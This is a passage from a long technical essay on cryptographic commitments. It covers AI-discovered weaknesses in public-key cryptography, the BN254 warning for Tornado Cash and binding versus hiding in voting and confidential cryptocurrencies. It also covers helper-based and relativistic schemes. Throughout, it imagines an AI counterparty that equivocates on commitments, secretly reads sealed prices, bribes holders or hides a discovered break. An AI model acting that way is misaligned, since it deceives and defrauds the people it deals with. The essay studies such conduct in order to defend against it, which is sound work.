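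According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks, in guidance published with the statement, to find and remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites, sign software and secure cryptocurrencies. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened these methods. For systems that cannot yet move to the post-quantum standards, it proposed using larger versions of established algorithms for now, such as 3,072-bit RSA. This suggests that the agency does not consider RSA of that size already broken.

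At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI clarified that the agencies were referring to other findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These findings are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

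The statement names no algorithm. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses remove a few bits of security or most of it. Since the post-quantum standards are unaffected, the older public-key systems based on factoring and discrete logarithms seem most likely to be affected, but this is an inference. Wang's conclusion that the discoveries have weakened elliptic-curve groups is also an inference. The companies have moved up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and critical systems will finish earlier.

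### The warning about BN254

A day later, a warning did name a target, BN254, an elliptic curve that many blockchain applications use for short zero-knowledge proofs. The curve has a pairing, an operation that lets a verifier check a product of two hidden exponents. The pairing also lets an attacker move a discrete logarithm problem from the curve to a finite field with elements of about 3,000 bits, where faster algorithms exist.

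Cryptographers already knew that improvements to an algorithm called the special tower number field sieve had reduced the BN254 curve's security margin. An auditor's report, Zellic's *BN254 security level*, estimates its security at about 102 bits instead of the original 128. The cryptocurrency Zcash had changed curves for this reason.

On 6 December, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation went much further, warning in an advisory that "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers" (quoted in CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit*, 2026). They named the privacy services Tornado Cash, RAILGUN and Privacy Pools, along with other applications that rely on BN254 proofs. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the Ethereum blockchain itself and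 ordinary wallets are safe.

In Tornado Cash, a user deposits a fixed sum together with a commitment to a secret note. To withdraw, the user proves in zero knowledge that they can open one of the deposited commitments, without revealing which. The contract pays anyone whose proof passes, so someone who can forge proofs can withdraw other people's money. Drake warned that a single forged proof could drain the service.

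Tornado Cash's four pools held about 306,483 ETH, worth around $444 million, and RAILGUN held about $100 million. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so no update can fix the problem. Drake and Sanso advised users to withdraw calmly over the coming weeks, with one transaction per deposit, to a fresh address they control. They also told users never to share a deposit note and to beware of fake recovery services. About 5,150 ETH left in the first three hours. Some other applications can switch to a different proof system if their users vote for it.

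It is uncertain how practical an attack would be. Drake considers it within reach of well-resourced adversaries, but CoinLab found no description of an actual attack. The older 102-bit estimate doesn't support Drake's view. If each step used as much energy as a hash on mining hardware, 2^102 steps would use about two-thirds of the electricity the world generates in a year. This comparison is rough because the steps of a number field sieve are not hashes. If Drake is right, an attack must take far less computation than the published estimate, which would mean that someone has a better algorithm. Nothing in CoinLab's report connects this with the weaknesses disclosed the day before.

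An AI that could compute discrete logarithms on BN254 would endanger the funds in Tornado Cash more than the secrecy of its old proofs. Tornado Cash uses a proof system called Groth16, whose public parameters have a trapdoor. By computing a few discrete logarithms, the AI could recover the trapdoor and forge proofs that look exactly like honest ones. An honest proof would still reveal nothing about which note the user knew, because someone with the trapdoor could have produced it without knowing any note. This makes the proofs perfectly zero-knowledge, just as a Pedersen commitment is perfectly hiding because it can be opened to every price. A past user's privacy also depends on the hash function that protects the note and on how carefully they chose their addresses.

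### Two ways to plan

A cautious planner could treat the AI as if it were unbounded, because nobody can put a reliable probability on an undiscovered algorithm, and anyone who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic and OpenAI reported what they found, but an AI bargaining for its own advantage might not. Cryptography Engineering observes that AI models produce many plausible but wrong results, and that checking them is now the bottleneck. But an attack on binding is trivial to check, because the AI only has to test whether a second opening passes.

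The alternative is to trust conservative assumptions with large margins, and the best candidates are hash functions and ciphers. Cook attributes their strength to a high ratio of "muddle" to mathematics, which leaves little structure to exploit with a new theorem. The slow progress against AES fits this explanation. A large margin can also preserve security after a serious discovery. If an AI halved the security of a 512-bit hash function, as Claude Mythos did with HAWK, finding a collision would still take 2^128 steps. But no practical margin is enough against a fast polynomial-time algorithm.

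Commitments also require weaker mathematical assumptions than most cryptography. Public-key encryption requires a hard problem with a trapdoor, and few such problems are known. Results by Naor and by Haitner and colleagues together show that any one-way function is enough to build either kind of commitment. Even if AI broke every public-key system, a commitment built from a good hash function could remain secure.

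No commitment can be both binding and hiding unconditionally, so a planner can have only one of these guarantees against an unbounded AI. The other has to rest on a computational assumption, but combining two schemes can force the AI to break two assumptions instead of one. The review group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, which works for commitments if both schemes have the same unconditional guarantee. For unconditional hiding, a sender can commit to the same price under the Pedersen scheme and under Halevi and Micali's. To change the price, the sender would have to compute a discrete logarithm and also find a hash collision. For unconditional binding, the sender splits the price into two random parts that add up to it modulo 11, and commits to one with the ElGamal scheme and the other with Naor's. The sender can't change either part, except with negligible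 probability, and the receiver has to break both schemes to learn the price.

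## When does each guarantee matter, and what have designers chosen?

Binding must hold only until the sender opens the commitment, while hiding must hold for as long as the value is worth keeping secret. Many designers have therefore made hiding unconditional and let binding depend on a computational assumption. This reasoning works well for votes, but it is weaker for values that the sender soon reveals anyway and for money that may sit unspent for decades.

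### The timing argument

In *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*, Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) consider a prover who wants to convince a verifier that she knows a secret without revealing it. The prover commits to many bits and opens some of them when the verifier asks. Cheating is "real-time" if it must succeed while the protocol is running, and "retroactive" if a party can do it later using the transcript.

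With unconditionally hiding commitments, only the prover can gain from computing power, and she must find a second way to open a commitment before her answer is due. The verifier can store unconditionally binding commitments and spend decades trying to uncover what they hide. Brassard and colleagues imagine an algorithm that factors large numbers in two weeks. It would ruin a protocol whose hiding depends on factoring being hard, but would not immediately affect one whose binding depends on it.

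Their main protocol protects both parties unconditionally, as long as the prover cannot solve the underlying problem while the protocol is running. After it ends, even unlimited computing power gains neither party anything. Cryptographers call this everlasting security.

How much this is worth depends on how long each guarantee is needed:

| Committed value | Binding must hold until | Hiding must hold until |
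|---|---|---|
| Price in the machine sale | The sender opens it, minutes later | The same moment |
| Vote published for auditing | The result is final, perhaps weeks later | Exposure can no longer hurt the voter |
| AI training record | The audit, perhaps years later | The record is no longer confidential |
| Hidden amount on a blockchain | The owner spends the money, perhaps decades later | The owner no longer cares who knows |

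### Where the timing argument weakens

In the machine sale, both parties reveal their prices within minutes, so an AI that learned to read the person's commitment a year later would already know the price. The AI can profit from reading the price only before it sends its own commitment, and from equivocation only if it finds a second opening for that commitment after the person opens theirs and before it opens its own. Both attacks must happen during the sale, so timing gives no reason to prefer either guarantee. Timing does matter if some values stay sealed, such as losing bids in an auction or the prices in a sale that the parties call off.

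An attacker can also start trying to break a Pedersen commitment as soon as someone publishes g and h, which may be years before the sender commits. In the discrete-logarithm scheme that Brassard and colleagues describe, everyone can share the same prime and generator, but the verifier picks a new element to serve as h for each run, so the prover has little time to find its logarithm.

A fresh h is less useful if most of the attacker's work depends only on the group. In 2015, the Logjam researchers spent about a week preparing for one 512-bit prime, and could then compute any discrete logarithm modulo that prime in about a minute. Nobody knows how to prepare so quickly for well-chosen elliptic-curve groups. But neither a fresh h nor a short deadline offers much protection if the attacker has secretly discovered a fast algorithm.

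### Repairing a commitment

Suppose researchers announce that a fast algorithm for discrete logarithms is probably a few years away. A sender with an unopened Pedersen commitment can commit to the same value under a hash-based scheme and prove in zero knowledge that the two values match. The receiver then relies on the new commitment.

This has to happen before the break, because a sender who already knows the logarithm can prove that the old commitment matches any new value. The repair protects only the receiver, but the sender has to cooperate. A sender who hopes to profit from the break will stall, so the parties need to agree on a date after which old commitments are void.

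Nobody can repair hiding in this way. If the sender used ElGamal, the receiver still has the old commitment after the sender makes a new one. The sender can ask the receiver to delete the old one but cannot check that it was deleted. If the old commitment was published, asking is pointless because anyone may have a copy.

The possibility of repair is therefore another reason to make hiding unconditional, but repair only works if there is a warning. If the break is kept secret, a receiver who relies on computational binding has no more chance to act than a sender who relies on computational hiding.

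### Detecting a break

A single false opening of a Pedersen commitment looks like an honest one, but two openings of the same commitment to different values reveal the discrete logarithm of h, which anyone can check. If the AI opened a commitment as 7 to one seller and as 4 to another, the sellers could compare the openings and prove that someone had broken the scheme. The AI could avoid leaving this proof by opening each commitment only once.

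Breaking hiding leaves even less evidence, because the receiver copies the commitment and computes in private without sending anything. The sender might grow suspicious if the AI's offers kept matching the secret floor exactly, but that wouldn't prove that the AI had broken the commitment.

Brassard and colleagues call an attack "daring" if it requires a party to cheat openly from the start. In their scheme based on factoring, the verifier supplies a number s that should be a square modulo n. If s were not a square, the verifier could read every commitment, so the verifier must first prove that it is. A false proof almost certainly fails. After the protocol, the prover can also ask for a square root of s, and an honest verifier loses nothing by revealing it then. The root lets her know for certain that her secrets are safe.

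### Fail-stop signatures

Fail-stop signatures use the evidence from two openings to protect an honest party. *On the Existence of Statistically Hiding Bit Commitment Schemes and Fail-Stop Signatures* (Damgård, Pedersen and Pfitzmann, 1997) considers a user with little computing power and therefore short keys. If she denies making a valid signature, an ordinary signature scheme cannot show whether she is lying or a powerful forger has broken her key. In a fail-stop scheme, many secret keys fit the same public key, and even an unbounded forger cannot tell which one she has.

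A scheme by van Heyst and Pedersen shows how this works in the toy group. The secret key is two pairs of numbers, say (7, 4) and (2, 5). The public key is the Pedersen commitments to them, 18 and 6. To sign a message m between 0 and 10, the signer reveals

(7 + 2m, 4 + 5m) modulo 11.

For m = 3 the signature is (2, 8). The recipient checks that 2^2 · 3^8 and 18 · 6^3 are equal modulo 23, and both are 1.

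Eleven pairs pass this check, and a forger who can compute discrete logarithms can find them all, but cannot tell which one the signer would produce. Suppose the forger picks (3, 1). The signer compares it with her (2, 8) and computes (2 − 3)/(1 − 8) = 8, the discrete logarithm of h. She can then publish the 8 to prove that someone has broken the scheme, so that everyone can stop using it. The forger picks the signer's pair one time in eleven in the toy group, but practically never at full size.

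Each key can safely sign only one message, because two signatures reveal the whole secret key. The signer also must not choose h herself, because she could then disown her real signatures. Damgård and colleagues therefore have her generate her keys together with a centre that the recipients trust. The signer is unconditionally protected against forgers, but the recipients are protected only if she cannot compute the logarithm.

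Fail-stop signatures divide their guarantees the same way statistically hiding commitments do. Damgård and colleagues prove that a statistically hiding commitment scheme yields fail-stop signatures if the sender opens commitments with a single message and anyone can check the opening. Conversely, a fail-stop scheme yields statistically hiding commitments if no signer can find two significantly different secret keys for one public key. All earlier fail-stop schemes had this property. They also build a practical fail-stop scheme that can sign many messages, using any collision-resistant hash function.

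In the machine sale, the same evidence would help a person whom the AI falsely accused of sealing a different price. The person could prove the break by combining the AI's false opening of their commitment with the true one. The evidence would not help against an AI that equivocated on its own commitment, because only the AI would have both openings.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and arguments

In a zero-knowledge protocol, binding protects the verifier from false statements and hiding protects the prover's secret. The protocol of Brassard and colleagues shows why. The prover knows true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, written as a circuit of simple gates. Each round has three steps:

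1. The prover randomly scrambles the truth table of every gate and commits to every entry.
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover opens everything and shows that she scrambled the tables honestly. On tails, she opens one row of each table and shows that the rows fit together and make the formula true.

A prover without a solution can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, so she fails each round at least half the time. Her chance of passing 40 rounds is less than one in a trillion. If she could equivocate, she would pass every round by opening her commitments to whatever values she needed. A verifier who could read the unopened entries would learn an honest prover's solution.

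Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used unconditionally binding commitments in a graph-colouring protocol that works for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Cryptographers call such a protocol a *proof* because even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. This suited the original model of zero knowledge, which assumed such a prover.

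Brassard and colleagues preferred commitments that hide unconditionally. Using these commitments produces an *argument*, which reveals nothing extra to an unbounded verifier but is convincing only if the prover's computing power is limited. They write that a verifier who sees a new theorem demonstrated this way learns that the prover has either a proof or "hot results on integer factoring".

Nguyen, Ong and Vadhan (2006), in *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments for NP from Any One-Way Function*, give one reason to prefer arguments, which is that a cheating prover has to succeed during the conversation, so the verifier needs protection only against present-day computing power. They also show that any one-way function can be used to build statistical zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP. Their construction uses a weaker kind of commitment, in which the sender commits to two values in turn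 and only one of the commitments has to be binding.

Fortnow showed in 1987 that few problems are likely to have a protocol that is both unconditionally sound and statistically hiding. If a problem has such a protocol, a powerful prover can convince a verifier in a short exchange that a given instance has *no* solution. Complexity theorists do not believe that every NP problem allows this. Unlike the theorem about commitments, this limit rests on a conjecture.

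Some problems do allow both, and a commitment scheme that Brassard and colleagues describe helps explain how. Two networks of nodes, G and H, are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of G can produce H. The sender commits to 0 by sending a random relabelling of G, and to 1 by sending a random relabelling of H. If the networks are isomorphic, the two kinds of commitment look identical, so the scheme hides perfectly. If they are not, no network is a relabelling of both, so the scheme binds perfectly.

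Suppose the prover claims that G and H are isomorphic. She needs hiding only if the claim is true, and the verifier needs binding only if it is false. The scheme provides the guarantee needed in each case without any assumption. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because no single pair of networks gives both guarantees.

In *Unconditional Relationships within Zero Knowledge*, Ong (2007) proves that an NP problem has a zero-knowledge protocol exactly when it has a commitment scheme of this kind, with each guarantee unconditional or computational as the protocol requires. Swapping true and false claims swaps hiding and binding, so an NP problem has a statistically hiding argument exactly when its complement has a computationally hiding proof.

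### Voting

Researchers who design verifiable elections often choose unconditional hiding, which they call everlasting privacy. Moran and Naor (2006), in *Receipt-Free Universally-Verifiable Voting with Everlasting Privacy*, observe that the assumption behind an election's integrity has to hold only during the election, but the assumption behind computational privacy has to hold forever. They add that the fear of exposure can be enough to coerce a voter. The cryptographer Adi Shamir had estimated that existing public-key systems would stay secure for less than thirty years, and a voter who heard this might hesitate to vote freely even if the estimate was too pessimistic.

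Pereira (2014), in *Verifiable Elections with Commitment Consistent Encryption*, explains a design based on this choice. In simplified form:

1. Each voter publishes a Pedersen commitment to 1 for yes or 0 for no, with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains one of the two.
2. The voter encrypts the opening and sends it to a group of trustees.
3. Everyone multiplies the published commitments together, and the trustees open only the product.

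Suppose three voters choose 1, 0 and 1, with random numbers 4, 5 and 6. In the toy group their commitments are 1, 13 and 9, and the product is 2. The trustees announce two yes votes with the combined random number 4, and anyone can check that 2^2 · 3^4 is also 2. Trustees who knew that the discrete logarithm of h is 8 could instead announce three yes votes with the random number 8, which would pass the same check.

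They would have to do this before the result became final. Pereira considers a later break of binding "benign", because everyone would know by then that the scheme was weak, and nobody could change the outcome. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) also states that only a real-time break can affect the result. Pointcheval draws the same distinction in *Efficient Universally-Verifiable Electronic Voting with Everlasting Privacy*. *SoK*, by Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues (2023), surveys numerous protocols based on the idea.

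Pereira suggested running the scheme on BN curves. Abrams reports an Ethereum Foundation warning about one of these curves, BN254. If the warning is right, an election run on that curve today could produce a false result, but the published commitments from past elections would still hide every vote.

Everlasting privacy often holds only if the attacker lacks certain data or certain devices can be trusted. In Pereira's design, the encrypted openings are only computationally secure, so an attacker who recorded them during the election could read the votes later. *Practical Everlasting Privacy* therefore considers a future attacker who can break the cryptography but has only the published data. *Enhanced Anonymous Credentials for E-Voting Systems* (2025) relies on the voter's device to keep the vote and the opening secret, and on a second device not to save or pass on the opening.

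*vVote* (2014) describes a similar gap in a voting system for the Australian state of Victoria. The system publishes only perfectly hiding commitments and values encrypted under a key that several parties share. With computationally hiding commitments, a single leak could have exposed votes long after the election. The designers claim that no single participant's data, apart from the ballot printer's, is enough to reveal votes, but they do not claim everlasting privacy.

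*(Universal) Unconditional Verifiability in E-Voting without Trusted Parties* (2016) makes the opposite choice. It aims to let voters verify the result unconditionally, without trusting anyone. Its privacy proof assumes that a commitment in the public key is computationally hiding, so votes could become readable if that assumption fails.

This choice looks better when the likely attacker has a secret algorithm. The timing argument depends on nobody being able to forge the result during the election. If somebody can, the forged total looks exactly like an honest one. A false result can also do lasting harm, even if someone exposes it years later.

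### Hidden amounts in cryptocurrencies

Cryptocurrencies need both guarantees to last. Bitcoin publishes the amount of every payment. *Confidential transactions*, which Monero and Grin use, replace the published amounts with Pedersen commitments. Suppose someone splits 7 coins into payments of 5 and 2. In the toy group, the commitment to 7 is 18, and the commitments to 5 and 2 could be 13 and 6. Dividing 18 by 13 × 6 gives 2 = 3^7, a commitment to zero with random number 7. By revealing this random number, the payer proves that the amounts balance without disclosing them. The payer also adds a range proof for each amount, because otherwise payments of 10 and −3 would balance too, and the payer could keep the 10.

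Ruffing (2019), in *Cryptography for Bitcoin and Friends*, explains why a currency that hides amounts in commitments depends on binding. Everyone uses the same g and h, so an attacker who computes a single discrete logarithm can open commitments to false amounts and create unlimited money. Nobody notices because the amounts are hidden.

Requiring everyone to move their money to new commitments before a deadline would fix this, but money would expire if its owner lost interest, forgot the deadline or died before moving it.

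Using ElGamal commitments from the start would prevent undetected inflation, but the range proofs would be larger. For a 64-bit amount, the smallest proof that Ruffing cites for Pedersen commitments needs 21 group or field elements, or about 700 bytes, while the smallest for ElGamal needs 161, or about 5,200 bytes. A more serious drawback is that a future quantum computer could read every recorded amount.

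Ruffing and Malavolta (2017), in *Switch Commitments*, propose a way to postpone the decision:

1. The payer publishes an ElGamal commitment, (g^r, g^m · h^r).
2. For now, the network checks only the second part, which is an ordinary Pedersen commitment, so the short range proofs still work.
3. If people begin to doubt that discrete logarithms are hard, the network sets a deadline.
4. After the deadline, anyone who spends old money must satisfy a check of both parts.

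Before the switch, the network does not check the first part of a commitment, so an attacker might try to prepare a mismatched pair. In the toy group, an honest commitment to 7 with random number 4 is (16, 18). An attacker who knows that the discrete logarithm of h is 8 could publish (9, 18) instead. This pair opens as 7 with random number 4 before the switch, but as 10 with random number 5 afterward.

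Ruffing proves that preparing such a pair is infeasible before the break. Anyone who could do it could also compute g^(1/x) from g and h = g^x, which is as hard as computing g^(xy) from g^x and g^y. Because the proof relies on guessing the second amount, it works only for a limited range of amounts and requires slightly larger parameters. If the payer publishes a correctly formed pair, the ElGamal check allows only one amount, however powerful computers later become.

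The amounts still become readable once discrete logarithms are easy. Grin removed its original switch commitments, and Ruffing then proposed a variant on the developers' mailing list in *switch commitments (again)*, crediting the idea to Pieter Wuille. The payer publishes a single element,

C = g^m · h^(r + H(g^m · h^r, g^r)),

where H is a hash function. Before the switch, C works as a normal Pedersen commitment. After it, an owner can reveal the ElGamal pair inside the hash, and everyone can check that it matches C. Grin's *Add switch commitment documentation* records that the project moved the switch into the random exponent in this way.

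Now only owners who miss the deadline have to choose between recovering their money and keeping the amount private. To recover the money, they must reveal the pair, which exposes the amount to anyone who can compute discrete logarithms. They can put off this choice indefinitely, and Ruffing hopes that a quantum-secure zero-knowledge proof will eventually let them move the money without revealing the amount.

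Contrary to what Ruffing states, the variant does not bind an attacker who becomes unbounded after publishing C. C is a single group element, and each amount can be paired with as many random numbers as the group has elements. If the hash behaves like a random function, C therefore has on average one valid full opening to every amount, and an unbounded attacker can search for a profitable one. With a 256-bit group and hash, this search takes around 2^256 trials, or about 2^128 steps on a quantum computer. Binding therefore depends on the hash function rather than on the hardness of discrete logarithms, which is still a large improvement.

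The variant also has a practical privacy gap, similar to the one in voting. The recipient needs the opening to spend the payment, and the payer usually sends it encrypted under a key that depends on discrete logarithms. A quantum attacker who knows the recipient's address can recover that key and read the amount, however well the commitment hides it. Ruffing proposes fixing this with a quantum-secure key exchange, which may be less efficient.

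## Can third parties, physics or quantum mechanics supply both guarantees?

Third parties and physical distance can supply both guarantees without relying on a hard computation, but quantum messages alone cannot. The classical impossibility proof assumes that the two parties are alone and that each sees everything the other sends. Every way around it drops one of these assumptions and relies on an honest helper, a distance or a physical limit. Computing faster doesn't help an AI break such a scheme, because it has to corrupt the helper, get a message across the distance or overcome the physical limit.

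### A helper who hands out secrets in advance

A notary could keep the sealed price and release it later, which *Relativistic quantum cryptography* (2015) calls the "trivial solution". But the notary learns the price and has to take part in every sale. Rivest's *trusted initialiser*, which Blundo and colleagues analyse, only gives the two parties related random numbers and then leaves. *VirtualIdentity* (2018) notes that this can happen long before the parties choose their inputs.

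A simple scheme of this kind works modulo 11:

1. The initialiser picks random numbers a, b and x and computes y = ax + b. It gives a and b to the AI, and x and y to the person.
2. To commit to a price m, the AI sends c = m + a.
3. To open the commitment, the AI reveals m, a and b. The person checks that c = m + a and y = ax + b.

Suppose a = 3, b = 5 and x = 4, so y = 17 = 6 (mod 11). The AI commits to a price of 6 by sending 9. The person knows only that 4a + b = 6, and every value of a satisfies this equation for some b. Hiding is therefore perfect, because all eleven prices remain equally likely.

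To open the commitment as 4 instead, the AI must claim that a = 5. It also needs a b that satisfies 5 × 4 + b = 6 (mod 11), so b must be 8. But the AI doesn't know that x is 4, and each possible x requires a different b, so it guesses correctly one time in eleven. With a 128-bit prime in place of 11, the chance is about 2^(−128). Some chance of cheating must remain because the AI can always guess, as Blundo and colleagues prove.

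Two valid openings would reveal x, here as (8 − 5)/(3 − 5) = 4, just as two openings in the Pedersen scheme reveal the discrete logarithm of h. But no public number determines x here, so the AI cannot compute it and would have to steal it from the person or get it from the initialiser. The person could read the price if the initialiser disclosed a, so both parties must trust the initialiser. They also need fresh numbers for every commitment, because using the same a twice reveals the difference between the two prices.

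*Secrecy without one-way functions* (2013) requires even less of the third party. Its "dummy" only receives values and does simple arithmetic. It generates no random numbers and does not learn what the parties committed to. The paper suggests that a mediator in a divorce settlement could play this role.

A tamper-proof device can also be the helper. In *Weakening the Isolation Assumption of Tamper-proof Hardware Tokens* (2015), the sender builds a token and hands it to the receiver. To commit to m, the sender makes 2λ pairs by randomly splitting m into two parts each time. The receiver chooses one part of each pair to see. To open the commitment, the sender supplies a λ-bit key, which the token checks before revealing all the parts.

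A dishonest token could change m only by changing exactly the parts that the receiver has not seen. The token has no access to the receiver's 2λ choices, and a λ-bit key is too short to convey them, so the chance of success is at most 2^(−λ). An AI that built the token would need another way to send it a message, such as a hidden radio. To learn m early, an AI that received the token would have to break it open or guess the key.

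### Several holders

The sender can also divide the price among several holders, so that no single holder has to be trusted. Suppose the AI hides a price of 6 in the line s(i) = 6 + 3i modulo 11, as in Pedersen's secret sharing, and gives four holders the points s(1) = 9, s(2) = 1, s(3) = 4 and s(4) = 7. When the holders publish their points, the person accepts the price if at least three points lie on one line. A single dishonest holder can't change the result, because the other three points still determine the line.

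This fails if the AI hands out bad points. Suppose it gives holder 3 the value 5 instead of 4, and holder 4 is its accomplice. No line passes through all three honest points, but the accomplice can complete a line through any two of them:

| Honest holders on the line | Value the accomplice publishes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 9 | 4 |

The AI can therefore wait for the person's price and then choose among 6, 0 and 4. To prevent this, the holders must check that their points are consistent before the person accepts the commitment. In one method, each holder receives a line instead of a point, and every pair of holders compares the values where their lines should agree.

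With such checks and private channels, both guarantees can be perfect as long as fewer than a third of the holders are dishonest. If the holders can also broadcast to everyone, an honest majority is enough, but the guarantees are statistical. Sharing the price also lets the holders open the commitment even if the AI refuses to.

With four holders, an AI that controlled two could read a sealed price from their points. It could also change the price by publishing two new points on a line through one honest holder's point. Adding holders raises the number it must bribe, deceive or hack, but this helps little if they all run the same vulnerable software.

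### Two senders who cannot talk to each other

*Multi-Prover Commitments Against Non-Signaling Attacks* describes a scheme in which two agents act as the sender. They share a random n-bit string r before the protocol and cannot communicate during it.

1. The receiver sends a random n-bit string a to the first agent.
2. To commit to a bit b, the first agent replies with x = r XOR a·b, which is r if b = 0 and r XOR a if b = 1.
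3. To open the commitment, the second agent sends b and r. The receiver checks that x = r XOR a·b.

For example, if a = 1011 and r = 0110, the commitment to 1 is 1101.

The scheme hides perfectly because r is uniformly random, which makes x uniformly random for either bit. Binding depends on the second agent not knowing a. That agent must send 0110 to open 1101 as 1, and 1101 to open it as 0. The XOR of 0110 and 1101 is 1011, which is a.

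If the agents have no quantum equipment, the second agent's two possible answers cannot depend on a, whatever plan the agents share. Both answers can be correct only if their XOR equals a, which has probability 2^(−n). The probabilities of successfully opening to 0 and to 1 therefore total at most 1 + 2^(−n), and an honest sender already achieves a total of 1 by picking a bit in advance.

*Zero-Knowledge MIPs using Homomorphic Commitment Schemes* (2023) gives a version for larger values, such as prices. The first agent sends w = ab + c, where b is now the price, c is the shared random number, and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime Q. Eleven possible prices form 55 pairs, so the chance that the second agent has correct answers for two prices is at most 55/Q.

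Being identical gives two copies of an AI no advantage, since the proof holds even if the agents share any plan and any random numbers. To break binding, one copy would have to send the value *a* to the other, or they would have to steal it from the receiver beforehand.

### Correlations without communication

Entanglement can break some two-agent schemes. Entangled particles give related results even when measured far apart, although they cannot carry a message. *Two-Prover Bit-Commitments* (Fillinger, 2019) discusses an error-tolerant variant that accepts an opening if 85% of the bits are correct. Without entanglement, the agents can get each bit right at most 75% of the time, averaged over the two values of b. Entanglement raises this to about 85%, so they have a good chance of opening the commitment to either value.

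The exact scheme remains binding against entangled agents, but with a weaker bound. *Experimental asymmetric relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) uses the result that entangled agents asked to open a random bit succeed with probability at most 1/2 + 1/√(2Q). For Q near 2^128, this bound exceeds 1/2 by about 2^(−64), so the strings must be roughly twice as long to give the same protection as against unentangled agents.

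Correlations stronger than quantum mechanics allows would break even the exact scheme. One example is a pair of boxes, one held by each agent, that take one input bit each and give random output bits whose XOR is the product of the inputs. Using a separate pair for each position, the first agent enters a bit of a and the second enters the bit b that it wants to open. The outputs pass the receiver's check for either b. The agents still cannot use the boxes to send each other messages, because each output looks random on its own.

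*Multi-Prover Commitments* shows that such *non-signalling* attacks defeat every one-round, two-agent scheme that hides almost perfectly. For schemes with the simple message pattern above, the dishonest agents reproduce the joint answers honest agents would give for whichever bit they want to open. If hiding is perfect, the first agent's answer does not reveal that bit. The second agent's answer does not reveal *a*, because honest agents do not communicate. The attack therefore transmits no information, but no known device could carry it out.

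A third agent prevents this attack. It must give the same opening as the second agent without communicating with either agent. Suppose the agents can open to 0 with probability p₀ and to 1 with probability p₁. If someone asked the second agent to open 0 and the third to open 1, both answers would be correct with probability at least p₀ + p₁ − 1. The XOR of the answers would then be a, which neither agent has seen. So p₀ + p₁ is at most 1 + 2^(−n), even with non-signalling correlations.

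This proof assumes that nothing the third agent does can affect the joint results of the other two. *Jamming Extensions of Quantum Correlations Lead to Hidden Superluminal Signaling* (Ramanathan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical effect called jamming, which violates this assumption without allowing faster-than-light messages. If jamming existed, agents in certain positions could open a three-agent commitment either way almost every time. But the paper also proves that adding jamming to ordinary quantum states would allow faster-than-light messages after all. To use this attack, an AI would have to discover physics that replaces quantum mechanics.

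### Using the speed of light

Walls and network rules may fail to stop two copies of an AI from communicating. A relativistic scheme separates them by distance and requires answers before light could travel between them. *Practical relativistic bit commitment* (Lunghi and Kaniewski, 2014) dates the idea of splitting the sender to 1988. Kent's *Unconditionally Secure Bit Commitment* (1999) added the constraints from special relativity.

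The basic scheme binds only until a signal could reach the second agent. Verbanis, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *24-Hour Relativistic Bit Commitment*, put this limit at 21 milliseconds for agents on Earth. They extended a commitment well beyond that by repeatedly committing to the string that would open it. The receiver also has two agents, one at each site, and the sender's agents share a list of random strings a₁, a₂, ….

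1. At the first site, the receiver sends a random string x₁. The sender replies with a₁ to commit to 0, or x₁ XOR a₁ to commit to 1.
2. Before light from the first site could arrive, the receiver sends x₂ at the second site. The sender replies with (x₂ · a₁) XOR a₂, which commits to a₁. The dot here means multiplication in a finite field.
3. The next reply, at the first site, commits to a₂. The sites continue to alternate in this way.
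4. To open the commitment, the sender reveals the bit and the last string in use. The receiver works backwards to a₁ and checks the bit.

The sites in the experiment were 7.0 km apart in Geneva, a distance that light covers in 23.3 microseconds. The sender had to answer each 128-bit question within 3 microseconds. Over 24 hours, the experiment used about 5 billion rounds and 162 GB of data, at an average of 0.5 MB per second. Checking the opening took 72 hours on an ordinary computer, but Verbanis and colleagues estimated that dedicated hardware could do it in about 90 minutes.

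The first row describes the experiment, and the others are estimates from the same paper:

| Distance | Duration | Data | Chance of cheating, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km | 24 hours | 162 GB | 7.8 × 10^(−10) |
| 7 km | 1 year | 59,362 GB | 2.8 × 10^(−7) |
| 10,000 km | 24 hours | 0.2 GB | 1 × 10^(−12) |
| 10,000 km | 1 year | 81 GB | 3.9 × 10^(−10) |

A better proof made long-lasting commitments practical. The original proof required the strings to double in length with every extra round, and an earlier experiment stopped after six rounds, which took 2 milliseconds. The newer proof limits the chance of successful cheating to at most m · 2^((3−n)/2) for n-bit strings, where m is roughly the number of rounds. With 256-bit strings, this bound would fall to about 4 × 10^(−29) for the 24-hour experiment.

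A five-minute commitment to one bit, long enough for the machine sale, would need less than 0.6 GB at the Geneva sites. If the sender opens its commitments almost immediately, the agents can be much closer together. *Quantum-Safe Identity Verification using Relativistic Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (2025) reduced this distance in an identity check from 60 metres to 30 metres, which light crosses in 100 nanoseconds.

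An AI cannot send signals faster than light, but it could attack the equipment. The receiver's agents in Geneva prepared their random questions in advance. A sender who stole that list could break binding, and a receiver who stole the sender's list could read the committed bit. An AI could also interfere with the GPS signals that synchronised the receiver's clocks, so Verbanis and colleagues suggest using local clocks that the agents synchronise beforehand. The proof for many rounds covers only classical attacks, so it does not rule out cheating by agents who share entangled particles.

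### Why quantum messages alone do not help

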